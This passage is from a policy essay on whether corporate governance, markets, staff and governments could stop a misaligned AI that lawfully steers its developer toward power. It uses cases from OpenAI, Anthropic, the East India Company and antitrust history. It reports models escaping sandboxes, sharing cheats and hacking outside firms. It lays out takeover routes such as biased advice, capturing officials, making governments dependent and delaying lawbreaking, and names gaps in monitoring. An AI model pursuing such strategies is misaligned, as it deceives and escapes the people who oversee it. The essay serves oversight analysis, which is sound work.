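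The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approves. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who thinks founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a new model for more tests. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

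Four of the seven founders can direct the special share that gives the founders this majority, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The arrangement protects the company from a rich buyer with bad intentions, but an AI that wanted the founders' protection would need the trust of only four of them.

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, and Sam Altman said in September that concerns about AI safety made 2026 the wrong time to do so (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Since a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. This gives it strong control over products, but a model could steer the company from the inside without being released. The foundation also received about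 a quarter of the company's shares in the restructuring, so it has more money for its charitable work when OpenAI's value rises, whereas Anthropic's trust gains nothing from a higher share price.

Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of Meta's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at the annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle complaints on the subject, The Straits Times reports. The activists had noticed a problem that threatened the value of their shares, but they didn't have the votes to make Meta fix it.

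An independent board with real powers can still lose to an owner. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, it left the brand's social mission to a separate board. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven US states then withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). A year later, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. Anthropic's trustees could expect similar resistance if they made a decision that cost other people that much.

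### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired its CEO, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Publicly, it said only that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

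The board had the legal right to fire Altman, and it acted before anyone could organize against it. It still failed, because the company was worth very little without its staff and the directors had given the staff no evidence that might have changed their minds. The staff also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

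Directors who wanted to get rid of a profitable AI adviser would also need evidence they could show others. In the invented case of the model that gives thousands of sensible recommendations, that evidence would be a statistical pattern in the close calls. It might persuade a careful researcher, but it would probably not persuade a sales team that had just had its best year.

A model is easier to replace than Altman was, though. Developers often retire models, and their staff don't usually threaten to resign over it. After OpenAI removed the popular GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, user protests led it to restore the model for paying customers within days, but it withdrew GPT-4o again six months later. A board could end a misaligned model's influence by approving an upgrade, even without suspecting the model, as long as the next one doesn't have the same flaw.

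### Investors and lenders

Lenders can stop a purchase without understanding why anyone wanted it. Large loans usually come with conditions, called covenants, which might require the borrower to keep a certain amount of cash, limit its other debts or ask permission before selling important assets. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can often demand early repayment.

Suppose a developer with $7 billion in cash has promised a bank to keep at least $5 billion. Its AI recommends spending $4 billion on a robot factory. That would leave $3 billion, so the finance chief has to refuse, however persuasive the AI's case is. But the bank only cares whether the developer can repay the loan. If the AI waits until the company has $9 billion and recommends the same factory, the purchase would leave $5 billion and the bank would not object.

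Auditors see more of a company's records than lenders do, and they check whether its accounts are accurate. If the developer's new gas plant lost value, the accounts would have to show the loss, so the auditors might question the discount rate behind the purchase. They would have no reason to ask why the AI had rejected 37 other companies. As a listed company, Anthropic will also need its auditor to test its financial controls, but newly listed companies are exempt until their second annual report.

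Public investors can sell within seconds, and a falling share price hurts a company that pays its staff and buys other firms with shares. But a share price combines everything investors hope and fear about a company. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at just over $97. The Tech Portal reports that one early analyst thought they were worth $92, while another set a two-year target of $155. When informed people disagree that much about a company's value, investors can't tell from its share price whether it is biased in how it chooses suppliers.

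Investors have the most influence while a company needs more of their money, as Anthropic and OpenAI probably will for several years. Meta's recent history suggests what happens afterwards. In 2022, Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds, partly because Zuckerberg was spending so much on virtual reality. One investor publicly asked him to cut jobs and limit virtual reality spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs that November, but the virtual reality division lost about $14 billion in 2022, $16 billion in 2023 and nearly $18 billion in 2024.

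Meta could pay for this with its advertising profits, and nobody could outvote Zuckerberg. It therefore made the savings investors wanted in other parts of the company, while the project many of them disliked kept growing. An AI's plans might survive a market panic the same way if it had persuaded a founder to back them and the rest of the business made enough money.

### Customers and rivals

Customers know what a model costs and how well it works for them, but they rarely know how its developer makes decisions, and most have no reason to care. They can leave quickly, though, and in 2026 many changed suppliers or added a second.

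OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company "wasn't even in the conversation" about AI coding agents early in the year and called its first two quarters "pretty rough". Its annualized revenue then grew by 70 percent in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (Perez, 2026). Business customers now supply most of its revenue, up from around 30 percent. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed over the same months partly because its models had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's. Anthropic's advantage in sales to businesses had therefore started to shrink after about two quarters.

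Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that these trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate is based on benchmarks, and the gap may be wider on long or unusual tasks. Even so, a developer that doubled its prices would soon lose customers who could accept a slightly less capable model for much less money.

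Rivals have a stronger reason than customers to look for a developer's weaknesses, and some could act on what they find by withholding computing power. PitchBook notes that a direct rival supplies some of Anthropic's computing power under a contract with a 90-day termination clause. If that rival suspected that Anthropic had lost control of its model, it could take away some of the model's hardware in about three months. Google also competes with Anthropic and sells it computing power, but it owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so it would lose a lot of money if it damaged the company.

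Competition limits how much money an AI can collect, but it doesn't favor well-intentioned models. A model that does excellent work for customers while steering its developer's budget would still succeed in the market. Rivals could examine the answers it sells but not the advice it gives its own company.

A developer that acts on a suspicion about its AI can also lose its lead over competitors. Suppose a developer is three months ahead, and its security team wants to stop using the best internal model for four months to investigate it. If research stopped for that long, the company would end up a month behind. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that its managers think about this risk. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless its AI can help build better AI, and that it won't slow down alone.

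A developer could escape some of this pressure by tying customers to long contracts, or by gaining the monopoly on frontier AI that Davidson described. It could also keep its best model for itself and sell only an older one. Customers then couldn't compare the best model with rival products, and rivals couldn't train their own models on its answers. The developer would give up some sales, but it might earn more by using the model to design drugs or trade shares. Its income would then depend much less on being better than OpenAI or Google at answering questions.

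### Staff

Employees are better placed than any outsider to notice that a model is steering the company, because they read the model's memos and can often look up what it recommended last year. They can also act quickly, as they did in 2023, but they used their power then to bring back a leader against the wishes of a board that had safety concerns.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the top AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to find a way to slow AI development if progress became too fast. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The employees did not threaten to stop work. They wanted rules for the whole industry, which makes sense if they expect any company that slows down alone to be overtaken.

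Both companies then held back some of their own work. OpenAI delayed its new model, Astra, and said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic stopped testing its models on cybersecurity tasks, and later said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

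The pauses show that managers at both companies will accept some delay and expense when they are alarmed. A series of break-ins had alarmed them. OpenAI's models had set up a secret message board during cybersecurity tests, used it throughout May and June to share ways to cheat, and eventually reached the internet. OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice, and two days after they cleaned up the system, the models got out again. The staff learned of the second escape only after the AI company Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

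A hacking victim can complain, but if a model persuades its developer to choose one supplier over another, even the losing supplier probably won't find out why. OpenAI's staff missed an escape that broke the rules and left technical traces, so they would probably find it harder to notice a tendency in a model's advice that broke no rules.

A training pause might not hurt such a model either, because the company would keep using its existing models and replace them later than planned. A misaligned model already advising the finance team would gain a few more weeks of influence.

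Staff sometimes object to lawful conduct, as many at OpenAI did to Brockman's political donations. They knew about the donations from public records and disliked what the money was for. They would have less reason to object if their company bought cheaper electricity or hired well-known safety researchers.

Employees' wealth also gives them a reason to stay quiet. NPR reports that Anthropic's employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Early employees hold much more than recent ones. If a long pause reduced the share price by 10 percent, the average employee would lose more than $4 million on paper. But someone with $44 million can afford to resign, and employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading.

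A single resignation can have some effect. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left in September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei responded with an essay urging the whole industry to slow down and independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised at the listing that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Yet the research organization METR had recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

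Independent evaluators might do better than the other groups, because they could have inside access to the company without owning its shares. They would need to see several years of the model's business advice, as well as its test results, to detect that it was steering the company by lawful means. Anthropic's agreement to admit evaluators is voluntary, so it could restrict what they see or end the arrangement.

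## Could governments stop it in time?

A government has powers over a company that owners, customers and rivals lack. It can send in inspectors, break the company up or take it over. Governments have done all of these things to very powerful companies, but usually long after the companies became powerful.

### The East India Company

England's East India Company probably gained more power than any other company has. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later monarchs let it raise soldiers and make war. For about 150 years, it mostly traded from fortified ports. In 1757, its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after Clive had secretly promised the throne to one of the ruler's commanders.

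Seven years later, the company's army beat the Mughal emperor and his allies. In August 1765, the emperor gave the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Perhaps 20 million people lived there. The company used the taxes to buy goods for export and to pay more soldiers. Its three armies had about 260,000 men at their peak and were at times twice the size of the British Army.

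The British government first responded by asking for a share, and from 1767 the company paid it £400,000 a year and kept its new territory. A famine then killed at least a million people in Bengal, and as many as ten million by the highest estimates. Military costs kept rising, and a banking crisis in 1772 left the company unable to pay its debts.

Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. The Regulating Act limited the company's dividends until it repaid the loan, put a governor-general and council in charge of its Indian territories, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. A law of 1784 gave ministers direct control over its political decisions. Parliament ended most of its trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, but the company went on governing India until soldiers in its own army rebelled in 1857. The Crown took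 over its territory and troops in 1858. Its shareholders still collected a yearly dividend of 10.5 percent until 1874.

After the East India Company gained its tax rights, Parliament took eight years to regulate it and 93 years to remove it from power. Parliament acted most forcefully after a financial collapse and a rebellion. If a misaligned AI gave its developer consistently good advice, lawmakers might have no such crisis to respond to.

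Some of the conditions that helped the East India Company no longer exist. A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach London, so the directors often learned of a war after their armies had fought it. A US official can phone an AI developer in seconds. But if a developer's agents make a billion decisions a month, officials may know as little about most of those decisions as the directors knew about events in Bengal.

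The company also depended on a state monopoly, which no AI developer has. However, its charter expired about every 20 years, and Parliament took away some of its powers at each renewal. A Delaware corporation normally has no expiry date, so lawmakers never have to decide whether it should continue.

Many members of Parliament owned the company's shares, and such conflicts of interest still arise. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry has not yet reached a conclusion.

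The largest difference between the East India Company and AI developers is that the company had an army. Even with an army, it ruled only people thousands of miles from Britain, whose government could abolish it, and it never tried to rule Britain itself.

### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil controlled around 90 percent of US oil refining by about 1880, ten years after John D. Rockefeller founded it, without using soldiers or holding a state monopoly. It ran efficient refineries, bought out rivals and got secret discounts from railroads. After Ohio's highest court ruled against it in 1892, it eventually moved its legal home to New Jersey, which had friendlier laws. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered its breakup into 34 companies. By then, competitors had reduced its share of refining to about two-thirds. Rockefeller owned shares in all the new companies,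 and the breakup made him richer.

AT&T ran most of the US telephone system and employed about a million people. The Justice Department sued it in 1974. In 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the department to drop the case because the military relied on AT&T's network, but the department continued. AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later.

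Standard Oil and AT&T both fought in court for years, but Standard Oil obeyed the order to break up and AT&T kept to its settlement. A breakup might be less effective against an AI-run company, because each part could keep a copy of the same model, whereas an oil company's refineries have to be divided among its parts. If the model had a hidden goal, it might end up advising several companies instead of one.

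### How long antitrust takes

US antitrust law allows companies to be large. The Supreme Court said in 1966 that a monopoly is illegal if a company gains or keeps it by improper means, but not if it results from a better product, business skill or luck. Officials therefore have to prove improper conduct.

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the payments that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly illegally. A year later, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. He ordered it to share some data with rivals and stop making exclusive deals, and Google appealed. Another judge ruled against Google in April 2025 in a separate case about online advertising.

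The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed Meta to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued over both purchases in December 2020. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, because the market had changed and Meta was by then competing with TikTok and YouTube.

| Government action | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US suit against Standard Oil | November 1906 | Court orders breakup, May 1911 | 4 years 6 months |
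| US suit against AT&T | November 1974 | Breakup takes effect, January 1984 | 9 years 2 months |
| US suit against Google over search | October 2020 | Judge sets remedies, September 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
| US suit against Google over advertising | January 2023 | Judge rules against Google, April 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| FTC suit against Meta | December 2020 | Meta wins, November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |
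| In-depth US merger review | Companies file | Officials approve the deal or sue | About a year |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce rules on general-purpose models, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| California's AI transparency law | Early 2025 | Takes effect, January 2026 | About a year |
| US order against Claude Fable 5 | June 12, 2026 | Anthropic shuts the model off that day | Hours |

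Merger review is faster because companies have to report large purchases before they complete them. In the United States, they must usually wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information. The European Commission has 25 working days for a first look and about 90 more for a full investigation.

These reviews cover only the purchase of existing businesses. A developer that builds its own factory, rents more chips or hires a rival's researchers one at a time does not have to report it. US rules also generally exempt purchases of non-voting shares, such as the 49 percent of Scale AI that Meta bought in 2025.

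If a developer bought a $2 billion gas plant on its model's advice, it would have to report the deal. Officials would ask whether the purchase reduced competition in the electricity market, but they would have no reason to ask how the model had chosen the plant.

### What the new AI laws cover

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The law's accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, which makes it more directly relevant to misaligned AI than anything in competition law.

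The Commission can fine such a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Because the limit is based on the previous year, the largest possible fine is small relative to the current revenue of a company that is growing very fast. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, so the largest fine it could have received in 2026 was about $138 million, or about 18 hours of revenue in that year's third quarter. An order to withdraw a model would hurt much more.

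California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so thousands of slightly biased recommendations would not meet the definition. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

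Laws that apply only when a company releases a model might not cover a model it uses only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws from the United States and the European Union. They thought a court could read "deploy" in most of these laws to mean more than public release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. A company would probably argue for the narrower reading, and the case might take years even if the company lost.

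Stix and colleagues also suggest that developers could tell the government about their most capable internal systems in exchange for access to energy and better security. Officials would learn more about what models do inside companies, but would also help those companies grow.

### What governments did in 2026

The US government's fastest action against an AI developer came days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not specify the security concern behind it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

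The Commerce Department used export controls, which also cover giving technology to foreigners inside the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as an escalation in the government's use of these controls on advanced AI models.

Anthropic later said that officials had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. The researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to find flaws in software. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same. Most of the public account of why officials acted comes from Anthropic, which had a reason to downplay the problem.

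The department let a small group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) describes this as an 18-day standoff. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises.

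The order would have done little about a model steering Anthropic from the inside. As Anthropic described it, the order covered the company's foreign employees but not its American ones, who could apparently have kept using both models at work. It also left all of Anthropic's other models available.

OpenAI had a similar experience two weeks later. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration approved which customers could use the most capable one. Sam Altman said he supported extensive testing but did not like "the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). The models became public on July 9. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government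 approval* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first release of an advanced US model through a government access process.

That process is officially voluntary, but a company that saw the government suspend Fable 5 has a strong reason to volunteer. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before releasing them to trusted partners. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers.

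The later measures were slower or less direct. On September 29, six large technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The next day, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry. On December 3, the companies met with officials and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", so they could catch a hack but probably not a biased budget forecast.

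In October, Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, led by National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy. It has 120 days to report, and its charter proposes considering whether developers should have to tell the government about hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. One of its vice chairs is the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating some of the companies concerned. In Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Representative Lori Trahan objects that the force lacks a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

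The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will go after foreign agents, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI, and it will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). These targets are all people or organizations, so a model that misleads its own developer would not obviously fall within the task force's mandate.

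Officials' own superiors can also undermine their independence. The Commerce Department's AI safety center is supposed to work independently, but the White House recently asked some of the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If the president's aides could influence a safety test, a developer on good terms with the president might face an easier one.

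Congress may become more active in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Trahan is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues say the new version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new ones. Auditors could then look for where one model might pass a goal to the next. Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to be able to halt the use of catastrophically risky models. Anthropic says it also supports letting the government block unsafe releases, as long as the law sets out a fair process. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four fewer than most bills need, and the president opposes strict rules.

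### Why lawful growth might not trigger a response

The US government acted within hours on hacking, a danger officials already understood. Its powers to deal with companies that become too dominant are slower. If an AI made its developer rich by lawful means, officials would probably have to use these slower powers, unless they came to see the company as a security threat.

A company that grew as fast as Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to grow would grow more than tenfold during a case as long as the Google search suit. If it also replaced its model every year, the model whose advice had led to the case would be several versions out of date by the time of the judgment. The judge would then have to set remedies for a company very different from the one that was sued.

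Emergency powers would also be hard to use against an AI-run company, because an official would need to describe the danger to a president, and perhaps later to a judge. The official could say that the company keeps making money and tends to favor more computing power when a decision is close. That is a weak case, especially when the company can show a good business reason for each decision.

A worried government may not need a strong case to act, though. Anthropic says US officials gave it only spoken evidence of a narrow weakness before they suspended a model used by hundreds of millions of people. If that is right, a misaligned AI couldn't count on being safe from government action just because it had broken no law.

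Other governments have moved against companies they thought had become too powerful. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's sale of more than $34 billion of shares two days before it was due to list. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized them in a speech. Officials with that power can act without five years of antitrust hearings, but they can also punish a careful company for offending them.

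A developer's size might also alarm people. Voters already disliked AI companies and data centers in 2026, when these companies produced only a tiny part of the world's output. A developer that owned a tenth of the country's factories would probably face demands for high taxes or a breakup even if nobody suspected that its model was misaligned. An AI might try to avoid this by spreading its developer's wealth widely, for instance by paying local suppliers high prices or cutting prices for customers.

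One way for governments to act earlier is to supervise AI developers as they do banks. Examiners inspect banks regularly, and regulators can take over an unsafe bank without first proving that anyone committed a crime. US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, two days after it announced a large loss. Clayton has mentioned risk-management models used by the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as examples for AI.

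Examiners with access to a developer's internal records could compare what its model recommended with what the company needed. They would still have to decide what counts as unsafe. A bank is insolvent when it owes more than it owns, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a company relies too heavily on its AI. Regulators could start with a simple test, such as whether the company could keep running for a month without its best model.

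### Could a company finish a takeover lawfully?

A company could become very rich and influential without gaining final control, which usually means power that nobody can take back. Its property and contracts depend on laws that legislators can change. Congress could tax its profits at a special rate, ban it from owning power plants, or buy the company. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would cost about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year.

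A president who acts without Congress may lose in court. In April 1952, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and he returned them. Congress could have authorized a seizure, and a company would have much more trouble defeating Congress and the president together. Forethought similarly argues that a country that outgrew the rest of the world wouldn't need to fear that half of its own economy would break away and outgrow the other half, because its government could stop it.

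Suppose Congress passes a law ordering a developer to shut down its model within 30 days. The company can lobby against the law and challenge it in court. If the company loses, an AI that has obeyed the law so far must either let people switch it off or break it. So a government that is willing to give the order, and has people who will carry it out, can stop an AI that stays within the law.

The East India Company got its right to tax Bengal through a formal grant from an emperor. He made the grant because the company had just defeated him in battle, and the company then used force to keep it in effect.

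To win without breaking the law, the AI would need to keep the government from giving the order. It could do so if the government depended on the company too much to risk harming it, or if the company had captured the people who would give the order.

#### A government that depends on the company

Companies have already used a country's dependence on their services to bargain with its government. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes a dispute in Australia in 2021. The government proposed to make platforms pay for the news they distributed, so Facebook restricted news on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The two sides reached an agreement, and Australia passed the law with changes the companies wanted. An AI developer could lawfully threaten to withdraw its model from a country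 whose hospitals and tax offices ran on it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also compare Alphabet's revenue of $183 billion with the output of countries, among which it would have ranked 54th. This comparison exaggerates a company's power, because even a poor country can tax people, jail them and raise an army.

A large country is harder to threaten, but its leaders can still fear the economic damage of acting against a large company. In 2013, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might hurt the economy. He later said that no bank was too big to prosecute. Lau and colleagues report a case from November 2026, when Nvidia lost about $1 trillion of market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. Its board said it did not plan to bring him back, but Trump then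 lobbied the directors, and they reinstated him 11 days after he had left.

Trump and Huang were already close, so friendship may explain this just as well as concern for the economy. Either way, the president pressed a company to restore its leader while lawmakers wanted to investigate the company. Democrats have since promised to look into both it and Trump's role.

Weinberger failed to stop the breakup of AT&T, although the country relied heavily on its telephones. The government could accept the breakup because the telephones kept working. Shutting down an AI model that thousands of businesses relied on would be more like cutting off the phone network. If it reduced US output by 5 percent for a year, the loss would be about $1.5 trillion. Officials would have to accept that certain loss, perhaps shortly before an election, to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

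Governments do accept large economic losses when they can see the danger. In the spring of 2020, they closed schools, shops and borders to slow the spread of Covid-19, and Britain's output fell by about a fifth in three months. They had daily counts of cases and deaths. A misaligned AI that stayed within the law would produce no similar figures, so the same governments might not accept even a much smaller loss to stop it.

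A government's dependence on a model only partly protects the model from being shut down. The government could first ask a rival developer to take over the most important services, then shut the model down. The US military gave itself six months to replace Claude. Switching is harder if the rival models are much weaker or have the same flaw.

#### A captured government

If the company lawfully captured a democratic government, it would have to do so again after each election. In November 2026, American voters took both houses of Congress away from the president's party in a single day. A new Congress can repeal an exemption that the previous one passed. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but it needs two-thirds of both houses and the approval of 38 states.

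An AI might do better by advising the officials themselves. If ministers, their staff and the opposition all used the same company's model, the model could steer each discussion of AI policy toward other priorities without bribing anyone. The officials might never think of shutting it down, or they might ask it for a report on the idea and find its objections convincing. This seems the most plausible way for an AI to keep its power indefinitely without breaking the law.

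The AI would still depend on people who could change their minds. A scandal, a factory accident or a convincing study by an outside researcher might lead officials to seek advice elsewhere. To remove that risk, the AI would need control over the police and the military, so that an order to shut it down had no effect. A company can lawfully sell software to both, but if that software refused a lawful government order, the AI would no longer be acting lawfully.

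An AI might gain power lawfully by getting the law changed first. A legislature could give the company's systems permanent authority over weapons or power grids and forbid officials to take it back, so nobody would have to disobey an order later. But a legislature that can grant such authority can normally revoke it, and soldiers and engineers might help it do so. Whatever the law said, the transfer would be final only if legislators, soldiers and engineers no longer had any practical way to reverse it.

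An AI could also obey the law for many years and break it only in the last step of taking power. The factories, robots and military contracts its developer had lawfully acquired would make that step much easier. Investigators who looked only for crimes might not find one until it was too late to respond.

Governments could make that step harder by not relying on any one company's models. An agency could keep two suppliers and practice working without either of them, as hospitals practice running on backup generators. The military could keep both suppliers' software out of the systems it would need to enforce a shutdown. These precautions would cost money every year, and if an agency asked a model for ways to save money, the model could honestly recommend dropping them.
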